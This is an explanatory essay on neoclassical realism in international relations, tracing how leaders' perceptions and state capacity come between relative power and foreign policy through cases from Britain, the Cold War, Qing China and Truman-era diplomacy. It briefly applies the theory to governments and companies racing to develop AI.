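# Neoclassical realism and the domestic politics of the AI race

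## What is neoclassical realism?

Neoclassical realism is a school of thought in international relations. Neoclassical realists hold that a state's power relative to other states sets the broad limits of its foreign policy. What the state does within those limits depends on domestic conditions, above all on what its leaders believe about the world and how much of the country's money and manpower they can command. Gideon Rose named the school in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (1998), a review article in which he identified a common argument in a handful of recent books about great powers.

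Realism itself is much older, and its followers often trace it to Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta. Realists begin with anarchy, which here means the absence of a government above states rather than disorder. A country that fears invasion must rely on its own means, or on allies whose help it cannot enforce. Much therefore depends on its relative power, which is how its material resources, such as its economy, population and armed forces, compare with those of other states. Anarchy and relative power together produce systemic pressure, meaning the incentives and dangers a state faces because of its position among other states. One common response is balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength or forms alliances against a threatening power.

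Neoclassical realists define power by a state's resources. They avoid the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, A's ability to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do, because it makes their explanations circular. An analyst who infers a state's power from the outcomes it achieves cannot then use that power to explain the outcomes. Neoclassical realists use a separate word, "interests", for what a state wants to do with its resources.

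### International politics and foreign policy

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the founding text of neorealism, or structural realism. Waltz treated each state as a single actor with a single motive, the wish to survive. Interactions among states create a structure that keeps each state from some actions and inclines it toward others. Waltz used this structure to explain why states in similar positions behave similarly even when they differ greatly internally. Scholars use the theory to study patterns among states, such as whether a world of several great powers sees more conflict than a world of two.

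The political scientist Colin Elman asked in 1996 why scholars should not also use Waltz's theory to explain the foreign policies of particular states. Waltz replied in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996), "My old horse cannot run the course and will lose if it tries." A theory of foreign policy would have to explain why states in similar positions behave differently, and those differences come from domestic factors, which his theory does not cover.

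Waltz made the point with a comparison from economics. In a perfectly competitive market, every firm faces the same situation, and any firm that fails to act as the situation requires goes out of business. If one firm makes a better product, all the others copy it. An economist can therefore predict what firms will do without knowing how they are run. In 1933, however, E. H. Chamberlin and Joan Robinson, working separately, showed that economists cannot use theory to predict how firms will behave in an oligopoly, a market with only a few large sellers. Each firm faces pressure from competitors but can still manipulate the market and manoeuvre among its rivals, so economists need a theory of the firm as well as a theory of the market. Waltz wrote that he had modelled his theory on oligopoly rather than on perfect competition.

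Outside pressure explains what a state does only when it overwhelms the state's internal disposition, which Waltz said "seldom happens". He held that anyone who analyses a particular foreign policy must take domestic politics into account, though people often read him as saying that it does not matter. But he doubted that anyone could combine internal and external politics in a *theory*. For Waltz, a theory is more than a collection of variables, and whoever adds a domestic factor has to show how it fits into a coherent whole, which he thought nobody had yet done.

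### Four theories of foreign policy

Rose was less resigned. He sorted the existing attempts to explain foreign policy into three groups and treated the new books as a fourth.

*Innenpolitik* (German for "domestic politics") theories trace foreign policy to causes inside the country, such as ideology, national character, party politics or economic structure. Examples include the claim that democracies behave differently from other states and the narrower claim that they behave differently toward each other. Rose objected that countries with similar domestic systems often act differently abroad, while countries with very different systems often act alike in the same situation.

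Offensive realists take the opposite view. They think anarchy usually makes security scarce, so even a state that wants only to be safe has reason to seek an advantage over others, and commonly ends up in conflict with them. On this view, the pressure is so strong and clear that internal differences between states are unimportant, and an analyst can explain what a state does by its capabilities and surroundings alone. But states in similar positions do not always act alike, and Waltz himself said his theory could not explain why.

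Defensive realists think that security is often plentiful. Threats are rare, and states generally balance against them in time to deter them. Trouble arises when military technology favours the attacker, because states that want only safety then begin to fear each other, or when a state misreads or ignores its real incentives. Defensive realists explain the second kind of case by domestic causes. Rose thought that these cases undermined the theory. He cited Stephen Van Evera, a defensive realist, who argued that a false belief that security was scarce had been a chief source of insecurity in Europe since medieval times. If states are wrong about their security that often, a theory of how they respond to their true situation explains rather little, and most of the explanation comes from the domestic causes added to it.

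Neoclassical realists put both kinds of cause into one chain. The table follows Rose's own comparison.

| Theory | The international system | Internal differences between states | Causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Innenpolitik* | Unimportant | Matter greatly | Internal factors → foreign policy |
| Offensive realism | Very important; security is scarce | Hardly matter | Systemic pressure → foreign policy |
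| Defensive realism | Important at times; the effects of anarchy vary | Matter greatly | Systemic pressure *or* internal factors → foreign policy |
| Neoclassical realism | Important, but hard for leaders to read | Matter | Systemic pressure → internal factors → foreign policy |

Defensive and neoclassical realists both use domestic causes, but give them different roles. In defensive realism, as Rose describes it, a domestic cause is a rival explanation for cases where a state has strayed from what its security required. In neoclassical realism, the explanation always starts with systemic pressure, and features inside the state then change how it responds to that pressure. Political scientists call these features "intervening variables", though "domestic filters" is a plainer name. Defensive realists would dispute Rose's description, since they regard their own theory as systemic, and Rose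 made the comparison to recommend the school he was naming.

### The imperfect transmission belt

Rose took his best-known image, the transmission belt, from Aaron Friedberg's *The Weary Titan* (1988), a study of Britain's relative decline around 1900. Friedberg observed that structural realists treat the assessment of power as a "reliable but invisible transmission belt". In their account, leaders correctly notice changes in the balance of resources, and policy adjusts. Rose denied that an immediate or perfect transmission belt links capabilities to policy.

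One reason is that people make foreign policy. The foreign policy executive is the small group of leaders and officials who assess threats and decide how to respond. They can act only on their beliefs about how much power their own state and its rivals have. In Friedberg's account of Britain, different parts of the government assessed power separately, and officials often based their arguments on simple numerical indicators that they favoured for their familiarity, whether or not the indicators suited the question. Britain responded to its decline haltingly and inconsistently, which is hard to reconcile with a single rational actor reading its situation correctly.

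Leaders may also be unable to draw on their own country's resources. State capacity is a government's ability to obtain money, people and technology from its society and use them for its aims. Two countries with equally large economies can differ widely in state capacity, and Rose expected such countries to act differently abroad.

Even when leaders' perceptions are accurate and their government is capable, systemic pressure may be too blunt to determine the details of policy. Rose compared the choice of policy to choosing from a menu. Relative power has considerable influence on which options leaders consider, but much less on which one they pick. Its influence can therefore be easier to see over decades than in the record of any particular decision.

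Rose distinguished power from leaders' perceptions of it. Neoclassical realists assume that something like an objective distribution of power exists and that leaders perceive it poorly. They also assume that this distribution affects what happens when states come into conflict, whatever their leaders believed beforehand. Constructivists, a rival group of scholars, argue that international reality is socially constructed and that no objective systemic constraints exist.

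The school's central prediction, which Rose drew from these premises, is that the scale and ambition of a state's foreign policy will follow its relative power over the long run. A state will seek more influence abroad as its power rises and eventually scale back as that power falls. The adjustment may not be smooth, because it depends on when leaders perceive the change, and a state with a weak government will adjust more slowly or less directly. The theory assumes that states want influence over their surroundings, and want more of it as they become able to get it. Randall Schweller, a member of the school, thought this assumption too narrow and wanted to allow for a wider range of aims.

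American history gives a rough illustration. Americans have broadly agreed since the founding that other countries should have institutions like theirs, but have disagreed about whether to set an example or actively spread them. John Quincy Adams warned in 1821 against going abroad "in search of monsters to destroy", while Woodrow Wilson took the country into a war in 1917 to make the world "safe for democracy". Rose would look first at the enormous growth in American power between 1821 and 1917, whereas a historian of ideas might look for a change in American thought and a biographer might look to Wilson's character. He granted that one would still need to know the content of the ideology to understand the specific policies of either period.

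The illustration also shows how loose the prediction is. Almost a century separates Adams from Wilson, and "eventually" could mean any length of time. If a rising state doesn't expand its ambitions abroad for thirty years, that might count against the theory, or the state might just be slow to do so.

### The first authors and the turn to the state

Other scholars wrote about power in this way before the neoclassical realists. In the 1980s Robert Gilpin, Paul Kennedy and Michael Mandelbaum each surveyed several centuries of history and found that foreign policies tended to change as states rose and fell. Friedberg, and later Melvyn Leffler, examined how a change in power came to affect the policy of a single country. Leffler found that after 1945 American officials worried less about an immediate Soviet attack than about possible future challenges to their wider environment, and that this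 worry came partly from America's new strength.

Rose built his school on four authors who continued this work:

- William Wohlforth, in *The Elusive Balance* (1993), treated the Cold War as a running dispute between Washington and Moscow over how much power each side had.
- Thomas Christensen, in *Useful Adversaries* (1996), argued that American and Chinese leaders used their conflict with each other to win public support for costly strategies.
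- Fareed Zakaria, in *From Wealth to Power* (1998), asked why the United States became rich so long before it became active abroad, and found the answer in a weak federal government.
- Schweller, in *Deadly Imbalances* (1998), explained alliances and foreign policies around the Second World War by the distribution of power among three leading states and by how satisfied each country was with the existing order.

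Rose called them "neoclassical" because, like earlier realists, they looked inside the state. He avoided plain "classical" because that label covered writers with very different assumptions and methods, whereas these four all sought an explicit theory that would apply to many countries. They used historical narrative, often based on archives, to trace how a change in relative power affected the decisions of particular governments. Nearly all their cases were great powers, so the early evidence for the school came from a narrow set of countries.

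The next landmark, the 2009 edited volume *Neoclassical Realism, the State, and Foreign Policy*, widened the range of cases to countries such as Canada, Italy and Taiwan. It also gave the state a more central place. In it, Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman used "the state" to mean the central institutions of government, as distinct from the country as a whole. They asked how those institutions help or hinder leaders in judging a threat, choosing a strategy and finding the means to carry it out. They listed features that could matter, including the government's capacity to extract resources, its independence from society, the influence of interest groups, and the cohesion of elites and of society at large. They also dropped the idea of a single neoclassical realist theory of foreign policy and spoke of a variety of them.

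The examples Taliaferro and colleagues gave show how they combined international and domestic causes. After the Cold War the United States had no great-power rival and strong domestic reasons to cut back, yet two administrations tried to preserve and extend its influence in Europe and East Asia. They argued that neither the balance of power nor domestic politics alone explains this, but that a mixture of opportunity abroad, low threat and political constraint at home seems to. They also claimed that any American president would have used force against the Taliban and Al Qaeda in Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001, whereas the 2003 invasion of Iraq also required a dominant executive branch, neoconservative advocates in and around the administration, and a tradition of liberal ideals in American foreign policy. The claim about Afghanistan is a plausible counterfactual, but they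 asserted it in passing and did not test it.

### Why the question arises for AI

Rivalry over artificial intelligence (AI) gives both governments and companies a race incentive, which is a reason to develop or deploy the technology faster, or with less caution, because a rival might get there first. For governments this is a familiar kind of systemic pressure, if AI does add to national power. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed and that starts from a neighbouring theory, goes further and treats AI as a factor that reshapes the sources of power themselves. A neoclassical realist would expect two governments under the same pressure to respond differently if their leaders interpreted the race differently, or if only one of them could direct its technology industry. The theory is harder to apply to frontier developers, the companies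 that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because Rose and the authors he reviewed wrote about states and built no theory of the firm. Extending the argument to companies is an analogy. It has some support in Waltz, who based his own picture of states on oligopolies, where competition constrains every firm but leaves it some choice. Only evidence about actual companies can show how much choice an AI company has, and whether its board or founders use it to slow down.

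## How do perceptions and state capacity come between power and policy?

Before a change in relative power can alter policy, someone in the government has to notice it and judge how large it is, leaders have to settle on a response, and officials have to find the money and manpower to carry it out. A state may therefore do little about a growing danger because its government misperceives the danger or because it lacks the capacity to carry out a response, and the two failures can look the same from outside.

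### Why leaders cannot read power directly

Waltz wrote that a "clear perception of constraints" offers many clues to how states will react. In *The Weary Titan*, Friedberg asked whether Waltz meant the perception of a scholar who looks back with full information or of a statesman who must decide without it. A government that does not know its country is falling behind will probably not seek allies. Friedberg concluded that any complete theory of balancing must explain how leaders estimate power, and he found that most existing theories did not.

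Power is hard to estimate because it has many components. Population, steel output, tax revenue and battleships can move in different directions, and there is no agreed formula for combining them. Anyone comparing American and Chinese strength in AI now has a similar problem. A war would settle the comparison, but leaders usually want the estimate to decide whether to risk a war. Rose reports further difficulties that Wohlforth listed. Some kinds of power are useful at one time and useless at another, states differ in how well they turn resources into influence, and a country's prestige can fail to match its military strength for long periods. Rivals also hide their preparations.

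Scholars, like statesmen, have trouble assessing power. Friedberg pointed out that mathematical models of arms races usually assume that both sides respond to a single observable quantity, such as military spending or stocks of weapons. But figures for foreign military spending are notoriously unreliable, and leaders may be watching something else. Older realists such as Hans Morgenthau admitted that assessment was difficult but did not pursue the subject. Morgenthau thought it came down to "a series of hunches", some of which would turn out to be right.

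Friedberg listed several historical events that are puzzling if leaders can easily judge relative power. Britain kept free trade after it had lost its industrial lead. The United States was slow to take over leadership of the world economy in the 1920s and 1930s. Declining powers often fail to attack a rising rival while they still have the advantage. These cases don't prove that leaders misperceived power. Britain may have kept free trade because powerful groups profited from it, and a declining power may understand its position accurately and think that a preventive war would do more harm than good.

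Schweller's account of Stalin in 1939 is a better example of misperception, because it includes the mistaken estimate itself. Schweller argued that Stalin counted Britain and France together as a third great concentration of power in Europe, alongside Germany and the Soviet Union. Stalin therefore expected a long war of attrition in the west that would exhaust everyone but himself, and he made a pact with Hitler instead of joining Britain and France against him. But Germany defeated France within weeks in 1940. Few governments expected France to collapse so quickly, so the error was hardly peculiar to Stalin. Schweller thought that if Stalin had known how weak the western powers were, he would have done far better to threaten Germany with a war on two fronts, which might have led Hitler to abandon his plans.

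### Britain, 1895–1905

Friedberg's main evidence came from the decade around 1900, when Britain was losing ground in industry, finance, and naval and military strength. In each area officials and politicians argued over a few simple figures.

The debate about industry relied mostly on trade statistics. Joseph Chamberlain, who left the cabinet in 1903 to campaign for tariffs on goods from outside the empire, and his free-trade opponents both used totals of imports and exports to argue that the country was failing or thriving. Those totals were a poor measure of industrial competitiveness, because British trade could keep growing while British manufacturers fell behind German and American ones. Chamberlain lost the argument, and Britain kept free trade.

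Treasury ministers watched taxes and spending, which the South African War of 1899–1902 had pushed up, and worried that both were near the limit of what taxpayers would bear. Later governments raised far more in taxes. The ministers seem to have misjudged the British state's capacity rather than the strength of any rival, although voters might have enforced that limit in 1903 but not in 1914.

Officials usually measured naval power by the two-power standard, a rule from 1889 that Britain should have as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined. The rule made sense while those navies belonged to France and Russia. But by 1900 Germany, the United States and Japan were also building modern fleets, in widely separated waters, and Britain could meet the standard and still have too few ships to control every sea it cared about. The government made an alliance with Japan in 1902,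 gave up trying to match the United States in the western Atlantic, and brought more of the fleet home. These steps were sensible, but Friedberg faulted officials for taking them without facing the fact that Britain was surrendering its naval supremacy in much of the world.

The army's hardest problem was defending India. Russia was extending its railways through Central Asia, and British planners calculated that holding the Indian frontier would take more troops than a small volunteer army could supply. Ministers renewed the Japanese alliance in 1905 and widened it to cover India, relying on Japanese soldiers to meet part of the shortage instead of introducing conscription.

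Friedberg found that new ideas about Britain's position spread gradually and unevenly through the government, and that periodic crises consolidated them and sped up their spread. Assessments neither adjusted steadily as new figures came in nor stayed fixed until a shock forced leaders to think again. The resulting policies sometimes hid serious weaknesses or solved one problem while creating a worse one.

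All of this assumes that Britain was in decline, which some historians dispute. Keith Neilson called the decline a "myth" in the title of a 1991 article that Otte cites in *British World Policy and the Projection of Global Power, c.1830–1960*. If Neilson is right, ministers who refused to ask for greater sacrifices may have judged the situation well. Friedberg's findings about how officials assessed British power are safer than his verdict on the results, because he worked from archives, which can show what officials counted and argued about even if British power was not falling.

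### Moscow and Washington after 1945

Wohlforth studied the Cold War, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each acted for forty years on its own estimate of the balance of power. The Second World War removed Germany and Japan as great powers but did not establish a ranking among the victors. Soviet leaders wanted influence abroad, control over international institutions and general deference in proportion to the power they thought they had. American leaders thought their power was greater and more varied, and tried to deny the Soviet Union the global role it wanted. Taliaferro and colleagues add that, in Wohlforth's account, communist ideology also influenced the Soviet estimates.

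Wohlforth found a recurring sequence in the disputes that followed:

1. Both governments publicly acknowledge that the balance of power has shifted.
2. Soviet leaders press for more prestige and influence.
3. Early results encourage them to continue.
4. Sharp crises reveal that the two sides have drawn different political conclusions from the same shift.
5. Neither side is willing to fight a war to find out who is right, so they accept a stalemate and tension falls until the next perceived shift.

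The years after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 fit this pattern fairly well. Nikita Khrushchev demanded changes in the status of Berlin, crises followed over Berlin and then Cuba in 1962, and relations then calmed. Wohlforth therefore rejected the view that the Cold War was a stable arrangement between two powers that behaved like sensible duopolists.

American perceptions could lag behind events too. Christensen argued that the Truman administration recognised the true distribution of power only in 1947, when it suddenly realised how weak Britain was. British power had been declining for years by then.

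Wohlforth's most detailed case is the end of the Cold War. The last round of tension was subsiding by 1983–85, and he thought it would probably have ended in a modest détente that changed little if Mikhail Gorbachev had not begun his reforms. Gorbachev believed both that the Soviet Union was losing ground and that the right reforms could restore it. With only one of these beliefs, he might have chosen a quite different policy. He would have had little reason to risk reform if he had seen no decline, and he might have tried to hold on to what was left if he had thought the decline irreversible. The full extent of Soviet weakness became clear only as the reforms went on, by which time the collapse was almost complete.

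Wohlforth thought that perceptions on both sides broadly followed real capabilities, but that nobody could pick an indicator, or an index of several, that would predict the pattern of perceptions without knowing it in advance. That is a considerable concession for a theory that begins with material power. Rose warned that critics might see perception as "a giant fudge factor", which scholars bring in whenever power and policy fail to match. The best protection against this is a record of leaders' beliefs written before the policy it is meant to explain.

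### Leaders who fear a loss

Leaders who judge power accurately can still make surprising choices because of how they weigh gains against losses. Jeffrey Taliaferro explored this possibility in *Balancing Risks* (2004), where he asked why great powers take large risks in peripheral regions, where their own survival is not directly at stake, and why they often persist after an intervention has begun to fail.

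He borrowed from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They asked people to choose between a hypothetical certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble's average loss was larger, at 3,200 pounds, but 92 percent of respondents chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80 percent preferred the certain 3,000. People seem to judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, and to take more risk when every option looks like a loss from that point.

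Taliaferro applied this to foreign policy. Roughly, he argues that leaders have some idea of the power and standing their state ought to have. If events push the state below that level, or seem about to, they see the difference as a loss and become willing to gamble to recover it. A failing intervention then becomes hard to abandon, because withdrawal would turn a possible loss into a certain one. Leaders who are content with their position should be more cautious. In this theory, an outside change can lead to a risky policy because leaders perceive a loss, even if no one misjudges the enemy's strength.

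His cases, drawn from imperial Germany, imperial Japan and the United States, include Germany's challenge to France over Morocco in 1905, the Japanese decisions for war in 1940–41 and the Korean War. By 1941 Japan's army had been fighting in China for four years, and the United States had cut off Japan's oil. Japanese leaders could have withdrawn from China and accepted a sure loss of power and prestige. Instead they attacked the United States, whose industry was many times larger than Japan's.

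A leader with no particular aversion to losses might have made the same decision, because if Japan was going to run out of oil anyway, war in 1941 offered better odds than war in 1943. Taliaferro's explanation is more convincing if the records show leaders choosing the gamble when they themselves thought a safer option had better prospects on average. He also needs evidence of the reference point from before the decision. Otherwise it's too easy to look at a reckless policy, conclude that leaders must have felt they were losing, and then use that feeling to explain the policy. The original experiments also tested individuals who were given exact probabilities, which cabinets don't have.

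### National power and state power

Perceptions and attitudes to risk matter less if a government lacks the means to act. Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power* is about the United States when it was in this position after the Civil War. The country became perhaps the richest in the world, but for a while it still turned down most opportunities to expand its influence abroad.

Zakaria's explanation rests on a distinction between national power and state power. National power is a country's total resources, while state power is the part the government can extract for its purposes. State power also depends on how easily the central decision-makers get their way. Suppose one country has an economy of 100 and its government can use 5 percent of it, while another has an economy of 50 and its government can use 15 percent. The second country has less national power but more state power (7.5 versus 5),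 so Zakaria would expect it to have the more ambitious foreign policy.

American national power grew quickly in these decades while state power lagged. Presidents and secretaries of state tried repeatedly to turn the country's wealth into influence abroad, but they had a tiny bureaucracy and could not get men or money from the state governments or from society. Secretary of State William Seward bought Alaska from Russia in 1867, but the Senate never ratified his treaty to buy the Danish West Indies. In 1870 it also rejected President Grant's plan to annex Santo Domingo.

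The modern American state began to emerge in the 1880s and 1890s, mainly in response to domestic pressures from industrialisation. By the mid-1890s the executive branch could bypass Congress or force it to go along with expansion. Victory over Spain in 1898 then made the country's new strength obvious, and dramatic expansion followed.

Zakaria tested this argument on dozens of opportunities for expansion, comparing what the U.S. government did with what several theories predicted. The main rival theory was defensive realism, which, on Zakaria's reading, expects states to exert themselves when they are insecure and face powerful, aggressive opponents. He found only scattered support for this. The United States usually reduced its commitments when it met real threats and became more active as it became safer, which fits an explanation based on means rather than fear.

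Still, it is hard to say how much of the later expansion came from new state capacity and how much from new confidence, because several things changed together in the 1890s. The federal government grew stronger while American wealth kept rising, and Zakaria himself found that leaders' perceptions of national power shifted suddenly, in response to crises and wars more than to statistics. The Senate's role is also hard to interpret. Senators who rejected the annexation of Santo Domingo may have stopped a willing president from using the country's power, as Zakaria's theory implies, but many of them may simply have thought it a bad acquisition. A count of missed opportunities does not distinguish a government that cannot act from one whose members don't want to.

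Suri's *State Finance and National Power* gives other examples of the gap between wealth and power. Britain repeatedly defeated richer empires centred on Spain and France, and Japan rose in the nineteenth century while China's far larger resources remained mostly latent. Suri thinks people make a similar mistake, which he calls the "innovation fallacy", when they assume that better science and engineering bring a country greater reach and effectiveness abroad.

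### Copying rivals, innovating or carrying on as before

One way governments can try to increase their capacity is to copy whichever state is ahead. Waltz expected states to do this routinely, because those that fail to balance against rivals or adopt their successful practices risk destruction. Over time, states should therefore come to resemble each other. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, started from the observation that many states copy late, partially or not at all. He noted that very few great powers have ceased to exist, which suggests that the penalty for failing to copy may be weaker than Waltz supposed.

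He called his alternative a resource-extraction model of the state. External vulnerability, meaning how exposed a state is to threats from others, gives leaders a reason to strengthen their country. State power determines what they can do about it. The two combine to produce four expected results:

| | Strong ability to extract and mobilise resources | Weak ability to extract and mobilise resources |
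|---|---|---|
| High external vulnerability | Copies the practices of the leading states | Struggles to copy, at least in the short run, and carries on with old practices |
| Low external vulnerability | Can afford to innovate for the long term | Has little reason or ability to do either |

Copying in this sense has to be voluntary. Taliaferro counts Egypt, Syria and Iraq, which selectively adopted Soviet doctrine, weapons and organisation after the 1967 war with Israel, but not the territories where Napoleon imposed the French military system.

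State power depends on institutions, nationalism and ideology. Institutions matter most directly, because they include the tax offices, ministries and armies a government uses to draw on its country's resources. Nationalism, which leaders can deliberately encourage, helps when it makes people identify with the state and more willing to pay taxes and fight for it. Ideology can help or hinder, depending on what people think a government has a right to demand of them. A population that distrusts central power will resist taxes and conscription that another would accept.

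Taliaferro illustrated the model with six great powers over three centuries: China, France, Britain, Japan, Prussia and later Germany, and the United States. He said only that these histories made his hypotheses plausible, which is a fair claim for six brief cases.

China and Japan make the sharpest contrast, since both faced Western imperialism in the mid-nineteenth century but responded very differently. Taliaferro (2012), in *Neoclassical realism and resource extraction*, describes how China's Qing dynasty could not mobilise enough resources to resist British demands while rebellions grew at home. Its defeats in the two Opium Wars showed how far its military technology had fallen behind. Reforms between 1862 and 1874 aimed to improve the army, create an arms industry and strengthen traditional Confucian government. They helped the dynasty survive until 1911 but did not stop China's relative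 decline. In Japan, news of China's defeat shocked the ruling elite, and an American squadron under Commodore Perry arrived in 1853. Samurai from the domains of Satsuma and Choshu overthrew the Tokugawa shogunate in 1867–68. The new leaders, ruling in the name of the young Emperor Meiji, then spent twenty years methodically copying European military, political and technological practices.

However, a prediction based on state capacity in 1850 would have favoured China over Japan. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, point out that China's government reached much further into society than Japan's. China had a long-established imperial bureaucracy, while Japan before 1868 consisted of some 260 domains that largely ran their own administration and armies. China also had more people and wealth, and its long land borders with expanding empires should have made its rulers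 feel less safe than those of an island.

Japan's leaders acquired their state capacity afterwards. The lords of the domains surrendered their registers to the emperor in 1869, and from 1871 the government replaced the domains with prefectures. It introduced conscription in 1873. A new land tax on individuals instead of villages removed the village headmen who had organised tax collection and resistance to it. The government modelled its army on France's and its navy on Britain's. A slogan that joined reverence for the emperor to hostility toward foreigners gave the reformers a shared nationalism. The Qing could not easily use nationalism, because the dynasty was Manchu, worked to keep a separate identity, and seemed foreign to many of its Chinese subjects.

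China's Qing government collected about 30 million taels of silver in 1800 and barely more in 1890. During the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, the court handed military tasks to regional elites, who then kept armies loyal to themselves. When the court raised taxes after the rebellion, provincial administrators granted informal reductions that cancelled much of the increase.

If state capacity explains the outcome, we still need to know why Japan could build it and China could not. Haym and Motin think the reason is "embeddedness", or how deeply existing practices had taken root. A state that has led its region for centuries has good reason to trust its methods and many people with a stake in keeping them, unlike a state that has long been weak. On this view, a country's past position in the international system shapes both what its leaders believe and whether its elites will support reform.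 Haym and Motin criticise other neoclassical realists for treating domestic conditions as if they were unrelated to the international system.

That is a useful correction, but their measure of embeddedness also has a weakness. They predict embeddedness from a country's earlier rank, which is a matter of record, but they identify it by leaders' and elites' resistance to new practices. That resistance is very close to the failure to reform that they want to explain. They also rely on two main cases, so many other differences between Japan and China could explain the different outcomes.

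### Telling a misreading from an inability to act

Haym and Motin stated their predictions before turning to the evidence. If they were right, Chinese leaders should have played down the need for reform for decades and officials should have resisted it, whereas Japanese leaders and officials should have accepted reform within a few years. Similar predictions can distinguish a government that misread its situation from one that understood it but could not respond. The predictions below follow from the logic of these two explanations and do not come from a published test.

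| Evidence | If leaders misread the situation | If they read it correctly but could not act |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential assessments from before the decision | Play down the danger or look for it in the wrong place | Describe the danger much as later evidence does |
| Requests for money, troops or reforms | Few, or meant for some other threat | Repeated, with a legislature, officials or regional elites blocking them |
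| Resources that leaders already control | Go to other purposes | Go toward the threat, even if they are too small |
| After alarming news | Policy changes soon | Concern grows but policy hardly changes |
| After new revenue or stronger institutions | Policy hardly changes | Policy changes soon |

The last two rows are probably the most informative, because they depend on what leaders did when only one of the two conditions changed. Public speeches are much weaker evidence than confidential papers, because a government may exaggerate a threat to win support or deny one to avoid looking weak.

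The presidents Zakaria studied fit the right-hand column reasonably well. They asked for expansion, other institutions refused, and policy changed as the executive gained strength. Stalin in 1939 fits the left-hand column, since he firmly controlled a powerful state but acted on a bad estimate.

In Qing China, the main obstacle to an effective response to foreign power shifted from misperception to weak state capacity. In the 1860s most conservatives at court believed that China could defeat the Europeans if it really wanted to, and they blamed its defeats on its own restraint. By the middle of the 1870s the court was considering a constitution and studying the Japanese model. Defeat by Japan in 1894–95 gave reformers more support, and in 1898 the Guangxu Emperor announced sweeping changes, which a conservative coup stopped within months. After foreign armies occupied Beijing in 1900, the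 Empress Dowager Cixi, who had led the conservatives, called for reform herself. The government reorganised the army in 1901, created European-style ministries in 1906 and tried to bring provincial finances under central control in 1909. By then its leaders broadly understood what was wrong, but they no longer had much control over the provinces, and the dynasty fell in 1911.

These stages overlapped, because throughout the years when the court underestimated the Europeans, it also avoided raising the land tax. It expected that higher taxes would cause revolts and that local officials would keep much of the money, which was a realistic judgement given the state of the provinces. The court therefore had reason to put off reform both because it underestimated its enemies abroad and because it correctly saw its own weakness.

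A state's weakness can also leave little trace in the historical record. A minister who knows that parliament will refuse to pay for a larger army may never ask for one, and a historian who finds no request could conclude that the minister saw no danger. The minister may even persuade himself that the army is large enough, because otherwise he would have to live with a threat he can do nothing about. Haym and Motin concluded that leaders' beliefs and the cohesion of elites were nearly impossible to separate, because embeddedness affects both. Governments learn about their own countries through the same officials who collect taxes and carry out orders, so a state that is bad at extracting resources may also be bad at finding out how many it has.

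## How can domestic politics make a state do too much?

Qing officials who expected tax revolts asked their subjects for less than the danger from abroad required. Leaders in a similar position sometimes exaggerate the danger instead, or provoke a dispute that makes it more visible. This can lead to overreaction, meaning a more competitive policy than the outside threat warrants. Schweller uses the narrower term "overbalancing" when a state misperceives the threat. But leaders who see the threat accurately can still overreact because a harsher policy wins them votes, money or allies at home.

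### Conflict as a way to sell sacrifice

Christensen's *Useful Adversaries* is about the hostility between the United States and China in the first decade of the Cold War. Rose notes that scholars broadly agreed that the two countries cooperated after 1972 to balance against the Soviet Union. Most scholars attributed the earlier hostility to ideology, domestic pressure or the psychology of leaders. Christensen tried to show that this hostility also began with changes in the international balance of power.

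In his model, leaders notice a long-term shift in that balance and decide that their country must become stronger. This takes money and effort in peacetime, for a benefit that may be years away. Many citizens will not see the need. Saunders, a political scientist, points out that most people have busy lives and rationally give foreign policy little attention. Even people who do see the need may hope that others will pay, because national defence protects everyone whether they contributed or not.

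Christensen calls leaders' ability to overcome this reluctance "national political power", and it plays the same part in his argument as state power does in Zakaria's. Leaders can adopt the strategy they prefer if the public is easy to persuade, but do too little if persuading it is almost impossible. Between these extremes, they can get their strategy accepted only by combining it with a more popular policy, such as a hard line against a less important adversary.

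The secondary conflict helps because it makes a distant danger concrete and protects leaders from a charge of inconsistency. A president who asks for sacrifices to stop communism in Europe will have trouble explaining why he is willing to deal with communists in Asia.

### Truman and China, 1947–1950

In February 1947 Britain told the United States it could no longer support the governments of Greece and Turkey. Truman asked Congress for $400 million to replace British aid and described the request as part of a worldwide struggle between free and totalitarian ways of life. The Marshall Plan for European recovery followed and eventually cost about $13 billion. Truman had to get the money from a Congress whose Republican majority had promised to cut taxes.

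His officials did not want to extend the same effort to China, where Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government was losing a civil war to the Communists. The State Department calculated that between the end of the Pacific War and February 1947, the United States had spent the equivalent of a billion dollars there without stabilizing the economy. George Marshall, the secretary of state, opposed sending American forces. Yet early in 1948 the administration proposed another package for Chiang, with $338 million in economic aid and $125 million for other purposes, which in practice meant arms. Some Republicans in Congress wanted more aid, along with American officers to advise Chiang's army.

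Christensen interprets the aid to China as a concession Truman made to win support for the Marshall Plan. Congress passed both in the same act in April 1948. The sum for China was small compared with the sum for Europe, so on this interpretation the concession was worthwhile for Truman.

The later consequences were worse. Christensen argues that after the Communists won in 1949, Truman and his new secretary of state, Dean Acheson, wanted to abandon Chiang, who had retreated to Taiwan, and eventually establish relations with Beijing. In January 1950 Truman announced that he would give the Nationalists on Taiwan no military aid. But when North Korea invaded the South that June, he sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait within two days. He was about to ask Americans to fight in Korea and pay for a general military build-up, and American defence spending more than tripled by 1952. In Christensen's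 view, Truman could hardly ask this of them while letting communists take Taiwan.

Mao Zedong took the fleet's arrival as American intervention in China's civil war. The two governments also had no diplomatic relations, so China's warning against an American advance into North Korea reached Washington through the Indian ambassador in Beijing. American officials discounted it, and Chinese troops entered the war in October 1950. Christensen uses Korea as his example of how a limited conflict can escalate even when the leaders who prolong it want to avoid war. He does not think the United States and China could have been friends in 1950, but he thinks they might have avoided fighting each other.

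The 1948 aid is better evidence for his model than the fleet, because officials approved it while expecting it to achieve little in China. The fleet also had military uses, since it kept the war from spreading to Taiwan and kept the island out of hostile hands while American troops fought nearby. Mao also had reasons to fight in Korea, since an American army was approaching his border. American recognition of his government in 1949 would have removed only some of his reasons.

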